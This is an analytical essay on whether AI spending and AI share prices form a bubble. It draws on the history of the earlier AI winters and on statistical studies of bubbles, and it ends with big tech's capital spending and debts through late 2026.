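| Asset | Approximate working life | Condition after five years of weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Railway route | A century or more, with new rails from time to time | Almost as useful as before |
| Buried fibre | 25 years or more | Can carry more, with better equipment at each end |
| Data-centre building | Decades | Useful, but may need new cooling |
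| Grid connection | Decades | Valuable while new connections take years |
| AI chips | About five to seven years | Little life left; a new chip gives about seven times as much performance per dollar |

In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that about two-thirds of its latest quarterly capital expenditure had gone on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If an AI company divides its spending that way, what it built for $100 billion could be matched five years later for about $42 billion, ignoring wear and inflation. The long-lived part would cost $33 billion and equally powerful chips $9 billion. With fibre, by contrast, most of the money had gone into trenches that would not need to be dug again.

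Better algorithms would let the old chips do more than when they were new. New chips would gain just as much, so users would benefit more than the owners of old hardware. The first few years after a crash would be the best time for hospitals and small companies to buy cheap computing power.

### Booms that people forget

Use of both the railways and the internet kept growing throughout a severe fall in share prices, but two cases can't show how often this happens. People compare AI with these technologies because they are well known to have changed the world, and a comparison that starts from successful technologies will nearly always find that use recovered.

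Plank roads are a less encouraging comparison for AI. From the late 1840s, American companies built thousands of miles of toll roads surfaced with wooden boards, which were much smoother than mud. Promoters expected the boards to last eight years or more, but they typically wore out in four or five. Tolls didn't cover the cost of replacing them, and within about a decade most companies had given up. Carts used the roads heavily when they were new, so early popularity didn't prove that the technology would last.

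Railways and the internet also already worked when their shares fell. Locomotives could pull trains in 1845, and websites could take orders in 2000. Their use grew mainly through added track, connections and customers, and depended much less on expensive research. These cases are therefore better evidence about the use of existing AI models than about research into new ones.

People also forget booms that paid off. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the British railway mania of the 1830s as "wildly speculative" but profitable for its investors. Share prices collapsed in 1837, and by 1841 shareholders were writing to the railway newspapers to ask whether railways could ever pay. Within a few years dividends had risen and the doubters looked wrong. Another mania in the 1860s added about as much track as that of the 1840s, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko,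 2022).

Investors in the 1840s knew well that railway shares had slumped in the 1830s and that patient shareholders had done well. Odlyzko thinks this is largely why they kept paying as prices fell. Their single precedent involved the same technology in the same country less than ten years earlier, but they were still wrong to expect the same result.

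## The two earlier AI winters

Unlike railways and the internet, much of AI did not yet work when its backers lost confidence. The field went through two slumps, now called AI winters. Writers usually date the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from about 1987 to 1993. But *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a computing history column in Communications of the ACM, argues that the 1970s were a decade of steady growth.

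### Large promises and few sponsors

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". AI researchers needed expensive computers and had almost nothing to sell, so they had to persuade a few rich sponsors that success was close. The most important was the American military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). According to Communications of the ACM, it spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at two universities.

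Machine translation lost its American funding first, after a committee sponsored by defence, science and intelligence agencies published a damning report in 1966. In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill to survey the whole field of AI. He had never worked in AI and spent 39 days on the survey.

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots". This included programs that played games or moved toy blocks around an imaginary table. He found the results so discouraging that he doubted whether AI was a single field. The council published his survey in 1973, with replies from other scientists.

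His main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possible combinations grows as a problem gets bigger. A chess player has roughly 30 legal moves in a typical position. A program that checks every sequence of four moves, two by each side, must therefore examine about 30^4 (810,000) sequences. For six moves, it must examine about 30^6 (729 million). A computer a thousand times faster would therefore see only two moves further ahead. Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when people had given them detailed knowledge of one subject, and that a general problem-solver was no closer than before.

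The American computer scientist John McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning. Much of their work went into finding shortcuts, called heuristics, that let a program ignore most possibilities. He also thought Lighthill had overlooked the field's main purpose, studying problem-solving in its own right. But McCarthy accepted that some colleagues had published predictions based on general methods that turned out not to work. Lighthill was right that those methods would not produce general intelligence soon, though he did not prove that better shortcuts were impossible.

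### Who decided to cut, and when

The British council had doubts before Lighthill started. In *Brain boxes*, Bushell (2025) describes the council's worry that AI research was not delivering results while laboratories at Edinburgh and Sussex were asking for costly American computers. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report. Communications of the ACM goes further and states that the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Michie's department was already divided, partly over access to computers, and one of its leading scientists, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, publicly sided with Lighthill.

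Lighthill's influence on American funding is much less clear. Congress had become uneasy about military power over universities during the Vietnam War and restricted defence research money to work with a military purpose. Communications of the ACM dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973, but KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, an online course, dates a similar rule for defence research to November 1969. Technology's Stories also describes ARPA cutting AI funding at the start of the 1970s because the promised machines had not appeared, and Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the agency's frustration with a speech-recognition programme to 1971–75. The general recession began only in late 1973, so it can't have started the cuts, although it may have made them harder to reverse.

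Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, according to Bushell. There is little evidence of how much total funding fell. Agar notes that historians of science have written surprisingly few general histories of AI. The American cuts hit a few famous laboratories hardest, and people from those laboratories also wrote many of the memoirs.

Research activity seems to have grown. SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. This was about 23 per cent a year, slightly faster than in the four years before Lighthill's report. Membership is a better measure of interest than of funded work, but this growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that research had stopped. Use of AI could hardly fall, because so few organisations used it.

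Some of the work that continued led directly to the next boom. Lighthill had praised Dendral, a Stanford University program that worked out the structure of chemicals, because it contained so much specialist knowledge. During the 1970s the same Stanford group built medical programs that also relied on specialist knowledge. In Britain, a 1982 review recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's AI staff and facilities. Roger Needham, who co-wrote the review, had broadly agreed with Lighthill nine years earlier.

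### How expert systems worked

The Stanford programs were expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these things are true, then conclude this". MYCIN, an early example, used about 600 rules to diagnose bacterial infections and was right in 69 per cent of test cases, according to Defense Media Network. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, compared the rules with the facts of a case. It could start from the facts, add the conclusion of every rule that matched, and repeat until it reached an answer. It could also start from a possible diagnosis and look for evidence.

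Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts, wrote the rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules behind it and asked the expert what to change. The most famous commercial system, XCON, checked orders for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and worked out which parts each customer needed. It began with 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

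Such results attracted companies and governments. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems in 1985 at around $1 billion, a typical estimate, not an audited total. In the United States, DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly out of fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government plan to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford group and co-founded three AI companies, campaigned for American spending to match Japan's.

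### Why the companies and programmes failed

Expert systems couldn't learn, so somebody had to rewrite their rules whenever products or practices changed. They were also unreliable on cases slightly outside those rules. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the team cost about $6 million a year, which DEC could easily justify if its claimed savings were accurate. A company that saved $2 million a year by using expert systems could not have covered even half that cost from its savings. A shortage of AI specialists had also pushed up their wages.

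Many suppliers sold "shells", which were inference engines without any rules, but customers spent most of their money on collecting the knowledge. Even a system that worked might save little. Senator gives the example of diagnosis, which is only a small part of a doctor's job. Similarly, reading images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time.

The hardware business failed for a different reason. Most AI programs used the language Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers, so Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and others sold workstations designed for it. Companies such as Sun sold general-purpose workstations to a far larger market and could spread the cost of improving them over more sales. A new design that cost $20 million, for example, would add $20,000 to the price of each machine for a company that sold 1,000, but $400 for one that sold 50,000. General-purpose workstations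 caught up at much lower prices. Wikipedia dates the collapse of the Lisp-machine market to 1987.

Strategic Computing assumed that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Speech recognition went well, but at the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the programme's most prominent project, a self-driving military vehicle. In 1988 the programme cancelled new spending on AI. DARPA then moved its computing research towards high-performance machines for numerical work, which shifted money from AI to other computer scientists. Japan gave up the Fifth Generation project's original goals in the 1990s.

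Disappointment came first in this winter too. As early as 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University warned a conference that inflated expectations could end in disaster, with failed start-ups, no grants and researchers renaming their projects to avoid the term AI. Budget cuts under President Reagan added to the difficulties of DARPA's programme. Share prices crashed in October 1987, but the American economy kept growing until 1990, and by then the Lisp-machine market and the military vehicle were gone.

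### Less money, but not the end of research or use

As McDermott had predicted, some researchers renamed their work, which makes the damage to research hard to measure. Mentions of AI in English-language books and other texts had fallen by more than two-thirds by 2010, which is one reason Communications of the ACM describes a two-decade slump. But some of that fall came from the renaming. Work on neural networks, the technology behind today's models, continued under the names "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also built on the self-driving research that DARPA had paid for. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

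Senator counted papers at an annual conference that accepted only AI applications already in use. The number fell from 30 in 1989 to 16 in both 1993 and 1994. This doesn't show how many systems companies switched off. Companies abandoned many expert systems in the 1990s, but software firms built rule-processing into ordinary products, including Oracle's databases. Few users of the tax program TurboTax would think of it as an expert system, but Defense Media Network counts it as one.

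### The comparison with today

| | The earlier winters | AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly public in the 1970s; public and private in the 1980s | Mostly private |
| Sums | About $1 billion invested in 1985 | More than $252 billion of corporate investment in 2024 |
| Revenue | Little in the 1970s; tools, consulting and workstations in the 1980s | OpenAI alone has a run rate of about $50 billion |
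| Users | Researchers, then specialists in large organisations | 800 million people a week on ChatGPT in late 2025 |
| Special hardware | Lisp machines, made in small numbers | AI chips, made by some of the world's largest companies |

Private funding protects AI from some of what went wrong in the 1970s. A research council could no longer halt most of a country's AI work by commissioning a single survey that turned out to be unfavourable. But private investors can all withdraw at the same time, and companies abandoned expert systems in the same years that DARPA did.

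Today's revenue and user numbers are the strongest evidence that another winter would be different. Simon's successors had to seek support by promising future results, and XCON was useful mainly to the company that owned it, whereas hundreds of millions of people already find some use for chatbots. Fenollosa (2025) argues in *The end of the winters* that today's models would remain valuable for decades even if they never improved. He expects an "AI autumn" at worst, in which researchers who lost funding would look for smaller, more efficient models.

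He is more convincing about the use of AI than about research, which now costs far more. In the 1970s a researcher could do leading work with a share of a university computer. Senator notes that the infrastructure large models need has drawn researchers from universities to companies, so a slump would cut the budgets that many researchers now depend on.

A repeat of the Lisp-machine collapse looks unlikely, because AI chips now have the large market that Lisp machines lacked, and sales pay for improvements. More compute also still makes models better, though each gain takes more compute than the last. In earlier AI research, faster computers alone did little to overcome the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities a program had to search as problems got larger.

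The sums support both sides. Corporate investment in AI was more than 80 times larger in 2024 than in 1985, even after allowing for prices roughly tripling. The two estimates use different definitions, but that could hardly explain such a gap. When the expert-systems companies failed, few people outside the industry lost anything. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that an AI crash now would spread much further. By late 2025 companies were taking on about $100 billion of AI-related debt a quarter, and American utilities planned to invest $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure by 2030, partly for data centres. The article cites an estimate by Gita Gopinath, former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that a share crash on the scale of 2000 would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth.

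Part of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' argument has weakened. It relied on Census data showing that AI use at large firms had stopped growing, but the rate later rose. Its point about debt and household wealth doesn't depend on those data. A loss of wealth of that size could cause a recession, which neither earlier winter did. In a recession, even hospitals or shops with no money in AI shares might postpone buying AI.

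One forecaster defined an AI winter as a halving of worldwide investment. Halving the 2024 total would still leave about $126 billion a year, more than 40 times the 1985 figure after adjusting for inflation. That would pay for a great deal of research on small models, but Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta expected to spend about eight times as much in 2027 alone, mostly on the data centres that the largest models need.

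## Statistics on many booms, and tests for a bubble in AI shares

To find out how often booms end in a crash, researchers have to define a boom first and then count every case that fits, including the forgotten ones, because a few famous cases can't show the rate. Other researchers test current share prices or news reports for signs of a bubble.

### Forty industries whose shares doubled

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested his claim on American share prices from 1926 to 2014, and a finance journal published the paper in 2019. They sorted companies into 48 industries and looked for run-ups, which had to meet four conditions:

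- The industry had at least ten companies.
- Its shares returned at least 100 per cent in two years.
- They beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points over the same two years.
- They returned at least 50 per cent over five years, so that a rebound from a slump didn't count.

The researchers defined a crash as a fall of at least 40 per cent from a peak at any time in the two years after the industry first met the conditions. They found 40 run-ups, and 21 of them ended in a crash. They then repeated the exercise for 31 other countries and varied the size of the rise required.

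| Two-year rise, both in total and above the market | American industries that crashed | Sectors abroad that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry in any month | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% (of 40) | 50% (of 107) |
| At least 150% | 80% (of 15) | 67% (of 51) |

A doubling therefore made a crash almost four times as likely in the United States. But Fama was right about average returns. On average, the industries that crashed lost 42 per cent over the two years and the other 19 gained 46 per cent, so an investor who bought all 40 would have roughly broken even. Selling at the first warning also meant missing gains, because even in the industries that crashed, prices rose another 30 per cent on average before they peaked. Health-care shares doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65 per cent a year for three years.

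With only forty cases, the true crash rate could easily be anywhere from 37 to 67 per cent, even if the cases were independent. The cases weren't independent, because the rule counts the dot-com boom four times (under software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment) and splits the boom of the late 1920s into several industries.

Greenwood and colleagues found that a crash was more likely if prices had risen abruptly, if they had become more volatile, if newer companies' shares had risen most, or if companies were issuing many new shares. Fast sales growth did not distinguish the American industries that crashed from those that didn't, though investors often cite fast revenue growth to defend the prices of AI shares.

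### Do AI shares fit the rule?

Someone applying the rule to AI has to choose which shares to count, which month to start from and what to compare them with. The table uses Nvidia and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which covers 30 chip companies. It compares them with the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, and ignores dividends.

| Shares and month of the test | Rise over the previous two years | Rise in the S&P 500 | Run-up? | Largest fall in the next two years, up to early December 2026 |
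|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, March 2023 | 108% | 3% | Yes | About 28% |
| Nvidia, March 2025 | 290% | 37% | Yes | 49% |
| Nvidia, September 2026 | 100% at most | Also rose | No | 49% |
| Chip index, December 2024 | 96% | 53% | No | At least 45% |

Nvidia alone does not meet the ten-company condition, but it shows how the counting works. The run-up of March 2023 counts as a run-up without a crash, because the price almost quadrupled over the next two years. The run-up of March 2025 ended in a crash. Someone who first applied the rule in September 2026, just before the fall, would have found no run-up, because even Nvidia's highest price that year was only about twice its price two years earlier.

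The chip index is a better match for an industry. At the end of 2024 it had narrowly missed doubling and was far short of beating the market by 100 points, so it did not meet the rule at that date. It could have met the rule in a later month, since it rose again in 2025. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 the index had crashed to 45 per cent below its peak.

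Using monthly data can also change the result. Greenwood and colleagues measured returns from month to month, whereas Nvidia's 49 per cent fall is measured from its highest price to its lowest. At the start of December, Nvidia's shares were nearly 40 per cent below their peak, just short of a crash by the stricter measure. The Nasdaq-100 had fallen about 20 per cent at its worst, well short of a crash.

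AI companies had also become too large a part of the market to compare simply with the whole. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman puts them at almost half of the S&P 500 just before the fall. Suppose AI shares start at 30 per cent of a market and rise by 150 per cent, while all other shares rise by 20 per cent. AI then makes up 47 per cent of the market, which has risen by 59 per cent. AI shares have beaten the market by only 91 percentage points, so they fail the test, although they have beaten other shares by 130 points.

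Depending on these choices, an analyst could have put the chance of a crash in AI shares anywhere from 14 per cent, the ordinary rate, to 80 per cent, the rate after the steepest rises. A rate near 50 per cent is reasonable for an industry whose shares have clearly doubled, but an analyst can't tell from the study whether AI was one.

A different definition gave a much less alarming figure. Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni's Meter Sees AI Bubble, But No Burst Yet* describes a tool from the investment research firm Yardeni. In October 2026, bubble conditions scored high on it, but the usual triggers of a downturn, credit growth and interest rates, scored low. Since 1965 there had been 54 quarters with that combination, and only 9 per cent of them were followed within two years by a bear market (a drop of at least 20 per cent) in the S&P 500. When the triggers were high as well, the figure was 42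 per cent. Nine per cent of 54 is about five quarters, several of which could have come just before the same bear market. The Yardeni figure also covers the whole market, so it doesn't rule out a crash in chip shares.

### Which inventions attract speculators?

In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu and colleagues looked for bubbles in the shares of companies that brought 51 major innovations to market between 1825 and 2000. Starting from innovations works better than starting from industries, because the companies behind a new technology may be spread across several industries. The researchers found bubbles for 73 per cent of the innovations. Bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public noticed it more and when other companies could build products around it, as they do with a new kind of computer.

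Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian version of an article from that magazine, makes the stronger claim that all of the most revolutionary technologies had a large bubble. Even if that is true of the most revolutionary ones, a new technology won't necessarily have a bubble, since more than a quarter of the innovations had none.

Sorescu and colleagues also chose only innovations that turned out to be important, so the 73 per cent applies only to successes and can't show how often a technology with a bubble became important.

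The companies in the 2018 study raised more new capital during larger bubbles. Companies can therefore use overpriced shares to fund research and equipment that cautious investors would not have funded. A company has to raise the money before investors lose interest, though Anthropic still listed more than a month after the AI peak.

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch made a point of including technologies that never had a boom in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). Their sample covers 88 technologies over about 150 years. Comparing those that attracted speculation with those that didn't, they identified four conditions that make it more likely:

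- People don't know how the technology will make money, or who will make it.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend mainly on the technology.
- Many inexperienced investors are in the market.
- The technology makes a good story, which leads people to the same hopeful view.

Charles Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic in 1927, for example, gave the public a story about aviation, and there were soon many aviation shares to buy. A new process inside a large chemical company could be just as valuable but would give speculators much less to bet on.

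AI fits all four conditions fairly well. Nobody knows whether chipmakers, laboratories or the businesses that use AI will keep most of the profit, and anyone with a phone can buy shares in CoreWeave. The fit was weaker for laboratories, because until late 2026 small investors could invest in them mostly through companies such as Microsoft, which have many other businesses. The conditions can help identify where speculation is likely, but not when it will end. It is also easier to judge whether a story is "good" after people have believed it.

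### How the Phillips-Shi-Yu test works

In 2015 Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the PSY test, which uses the shape of a rise, whereas base rates use only its size. Dow Jones (2014) reported that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas were already trying out the test.

The idea comes from the theory of a bubble among rational investors. Someone who knows that a share is overpriced will hold it only in the hope of selling it for even more. The overpriced part must therefore grow at the rate of return that investors require, and growth of this kind speeds up as the amount gets larger. PSY looks for it in five steps:

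1. Choose a measure of price relative to fundamentals, such as a share's price divided by its yearly dividend. Call it y.
2. Take a window of months and fit the equation: change in y = a + b × last month's y + recent changes + noise. If b is zero, y wanders without any pull, which statisticians call a random walk. If b is above zero, y grows faster the higher it gets, which they call explosive.
3. Divide b by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it is. Repeat this with every possible earlier starting month, keep the same final month, and record the largest result.
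4. Compare that result with results from simulated random walks. If fewer than 5 per cent of the simulations score as high, the test reports explosive growth.
5. Move the final month forward and start again. The bubble begins when the result first rises above the threshold and ends when it drops back.

If b is 0.02 and the other terms are zero, a price of 50 times the dividend should rise to 51 times the next month, and a price of 100 times the dividend should rise to 102 times. The test uses many windows because a test on the whole history can miss a bubble that has burst, since the collapse cancels out the rise. Ten years of monthly figures, with the usual shortest window of 21 months, give 5,050 windows.

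In *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) applied Phillips and Shi's own test to the Nasdaq and seven large technology companies from January 2017 to January 2025. For the companies, they allowed for movements in the wider market and the industry. They found bubbles from December 2022, the month after ChatGPT appeared, in the Nasdaq and in every company except Apple.

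### A useful technology can set off the test

PSY assumes that without a bubble, the price follows a random walk. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fails while a general-purpose technology is spreading. The technology makes dividends grow faster for some years, then the effect fades. Investors who expect this will pay more for shares as the years of faster growth get closer.

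In their model the value of those expected gains follows a simple rule. T is the part of the price, on a logarithmic scale, that comes from the technology:

T next year = (T this year − extra dividend growth next year) / 0.97

Suppose the extra growth is still some years away and T is 0.30, which makes the share about 35 per cent more expensive than it would be without the technology. Next year T is 0.30 / 0.97, or about 0.309. In the same model, a bubble of 0.30 would also be expected to grow to 0.30 / 0.97, so a test that uses only prices cannot tell them apart.

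Chen and colleagues then simulated markets that had a new technology but no bubble. A test with a 5 per cent threshold should raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of these markets. The PSY test raised one in 93 per cent of them when applied to prices with the long-run trend removed, and in 100 per cent when applied to the ratio of price to dividend. The false alarms continued when the researchers changed how the technology's effect varied over time.

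To correct for this, they estimated how share prices had moved with productivity, investment in information technology and the number of patents in an earlier, calmer period. They subtracted the part of the price that these three measures explained and ran PSY on the remainder. For the dot-com boom, the ordinary test gave a brief signal in May 1996 and a longer one from November 1999 to March 2000. The adjusted test gave only one signal, from December 1999 to March 2000. For the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, the adjusted test found no explosive growth in the index, even when they changed the earlier period in 121 ways.

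A bubble can also raise the three measures, which weakens the method. When share prices are high, companies raise money easily and spend more on computers, which makes the technology look more valuable. If prices are 30 per cent too high and the adjustment attributes a third of that to technology, the test can detect only the remaining 20 points. This error could be large for AI, because many investors worry about the spending on data centres itself. Chen and colleagues accept this and treat the result as a limit on how much explosive growth remained. They do not claim that nobody was speculating. Their further checks also showed that the link between share prices and the three measures had changed over time.

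Chen and colleagues' criticism of PSY is better supported than their verdict on AI, because their simulations don't depend on how well patents or productivity measure a technology. PSY signals during the spread of AI, including those Basele and colleagues found, are weak evidence of a bubble on their own. The two papers also disagree about Apple. Basele and colleagues found a bubble from late 2022 in all of the seven companies except Apple, but Apple and Tesla were the only two that still showed signs of one after Chen and colleagues made their adjustment.

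### One verdict for each layer of the industry

Wang and Chen's *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* divides AI into chips, cloud services, data centres, models, software and start-ups, because they think it is a mistake to ask whether AI as a whole is a bubble. For each layer, they propose combining estimates of what the companies are worth, PSY-type tests, measures of hype and share sales, and calculations of whether capital spending will pay for itself. They also include a method for detecting prices that rise faster than exponentially, with swings that come closer and closer together.

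They concluded in May 2026 that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw the most danger in highly valued private laboratories, speculative data-centre projects and software companies with thin profits. The largest listed suppliers looked safer because their high margins and revenue supported their share prices.

They base this verdict on their reading of other people's evidence. The paper sets out how to run the combined tests but describes that design as illustrative. One of its tools is the gap between a share's price and its estimated value, and a small change in assumptions can remove the gap. Suppose a share costs $150 and will pay $4 next year. If investors require a return of 8 per cent a year and the payment grows by 4 per cent a year for ever, the share is worth 4 / (0.08 − 0.04) = $100 and looks expensive. If the payment grows by 5.5 per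 cent a year, the share is worth $160 and looks cheap.

Nvidia lost almost half its value in the autumn, even though it had as much revenue as any supplier, which weakened the case for distinguishing between layers. Its shares could have fallen that far without having been overpriced in May, but healthy sales clearly did not protect its shareholders.

### Reading 170 years of The Economist

The highest figure for an AI bubble comes from *Crying Wolf* (2026), a working paper by Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of London Business School and the University of Cambridge. They used language models to read almost 796,000 articles from The Economist, a British weekly founded in 1843. The models picked out the articles with real discussion of financial markets and scored each one for signs of speculation, according to Wilkins (2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting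 at This Exact Moment*).

newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a report by CNBC, lists the five most telling signs: strong speculative stories, warnings from regulators, evidence of excessive speculation, worries about valuations and descriptions of euphoria. The researchers combined such scores into a monthly index and compared it with 22 past bubbles in ten countries. Three statistical models then turned the scores into a probability that a given month belonged to a bubble.

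For September 2026, one model gave 97 per cent and the other two about 40 per cent. DonanımHaber's *170 yıllık finans tarihi incelendi* says the researchers preferred the first model. Kurir's *Svetu preti finansijski krah* reports that the same model gave 92 per cent for 2000 and 97 per cent for 2007, and stresses that these figures are not probabilities of a crash.

High scores before famous bubbles are less impressive than they look, because the researchers built the models by studying past bubbles. Judging those scores also requires knowing how often the score passed 90 per cent when there was no bubble. The index distinguishes bubble months from normal months only moderately well. A randomly chosen bubble month scores higher than a randomly chosen normal month 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the dot-com bubble the figure is 94 per cent.

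Hindsight may have improved those results. A language model that reads an 1845 article about railway shares was probably also trained on accounts of what happened to them. Its training data couldn't have covered events after September 2026, so the index may be less accurate now than it was on old bubbles. newmoney reports that the researchers acknowledge the problem.

They also found that the press warns far too often. The articles implied an average chance of about 20 per cent that the market would collapse within six months, but that happened only 5.7 per cent of the time. A rise in warnings above their usual level was more informative, as it tended to come before weak Nasdaq returns over the next one to two years, even after the researchers allowed for valuations and interest rates. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* suggests that the long slump after 2000 probably accounts for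 much of this pattern. The warnings often came months or years before the peak.

According to the blog The Evidence-Based Investor, Robin Greenwood and a co-author reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the press hardly ever warns of bubbles. The Economist, a sceptical weekly, may differ from most financial news. If so, it is a useful record of warnings but a poor guide to what ordinary investors were reading.

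### Why the studies can disagree

| Study | Evidence | Latest data | Sign of a bubble | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Share prices | January 2025 | Explosive growth | Bubbles in the Nasdaq and six of seven companies |
| Chen and colleagues | Share prices, productivity, IT investment, patents | 2025 | Explosive growth that technology doesn't explain | None in the index; signals for Tesla and Apple |
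| Wang and Chen | Review of evidence on each layer | May 2026 | Prices above what future earnings justify | Bubbles in some layers |
| Grotteria and colleagues | Articles in The Economist | September 2026 | Resemblance to 22 past bubbles | 97% in one model, about 40% in two others |

Some of these results are compatible. Shares could have been reasonably priced in 2025 and too expensive by September 2026. A magazine's writers could worry about a high but steady price, which the PSY test would not flag because it detects accelerating growth. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* says that high valuations are fairly good at predicting poor returns over ten years but useless over one. A market can therefore be expensive for a long time without any explosive move in prices.

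Running Chen and colleagues' adjusted test on prices up to September 2026 would show how much of the disagreement comes from studying different dates. If the test still found no bubble, the disagreement would be mostly about how to define one. The fall in prices that autumn can't settle it, because in Pástor and Veronesi's model shares fall steeply even though nobody has made a mistake. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports only the view that AI shares were expensive and at high risk of a large fall in 2026, and that no method had shown how much of their price was a bubble.

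None of these studies measures what happens to the use of AI, and the base rates don't cover use either. Greenwood and colleagues count car makers in the late 1920s and software companies in the late 1990s among their 21 crashes, but Americans had more cars and far more software ten years later. To learn how a crash usually affects use, researchers would need sales or user numbers for all 40 industries, including the 19 that didn't crash.

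## AI company finances and the fall in share prices, 2025 to December 2026

Spending on AI rose in the autumn of 2026 while the price of AI shares fell. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more on data centres and chips from July to September than in any earlier quarter, and they hardly changed their spending plans for the year. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia's shares lost nearly half their value.

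### Capital spending is outrunning cash flow

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the four companies' capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion. That is 84 per cent of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. The Financial Times counted about $410 billion for 2025, and the companies plan to spend a total of $720–740 billion in 2026.

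| Planned spending in 2026, $ billion | As of January | As of July | As of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

The Taiwanese news site UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports that Microsoft's October figure was lower because outside firms were late in delivering computing capacity it had ordered, not because Microsoft had changed its plans. The delay pushed some of the spending into 2027.

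The lowest published total for third-quarter spending is $203 billion. Totals differ mostly because some leave out finance leases, under which a company pays for equipment in instalments and treats it as its own. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion including these leases and apparently $39.4 billion without them.

Most of these companies now spend more on property and equipment than their operations generate in cash. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the four and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operating cash flow. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Together, the five companies' capital spending was about 116 per cent of their operating cash flow, close to the 113 per cent that van Nieuwerburgh calculated from the companies' forecasts for the year.

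Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital spending. In the third quarter it was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, according to *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, an article on the Ukrainian site Finance.ua that relays the Financial Times. This was Meta's first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed in 2012. A year earlier, the three companies had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion. These figures come from quarterly reports, which auditors check less thoroughly than annual accounts.

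### Debts and promises to pay

The companies make up the difference by borrowing and selling shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026). Meta plans to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever.

Much of what the five companies owe doesn't count as debt yet. Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* (2026) summarises an analysis by the credit-rating agency Moody's. In mid-2026 the companies had about $770 billion of debt, as Moody's adjusts it, and another $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly fall outside that measure. About $1 trillion of the commitments were data-centre leases that the companies had signed but would not pay rent on until the buildings were finished.

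Another UDN article reports that by the end of September, Alphabet alone had promised to buy $924 billion of goods and services and had a further $152 billion of future leases and other obligations. Moody's thinks most of the five can take on more debt, but expects higher borrowing costs to restrain the financially weaker companies first.

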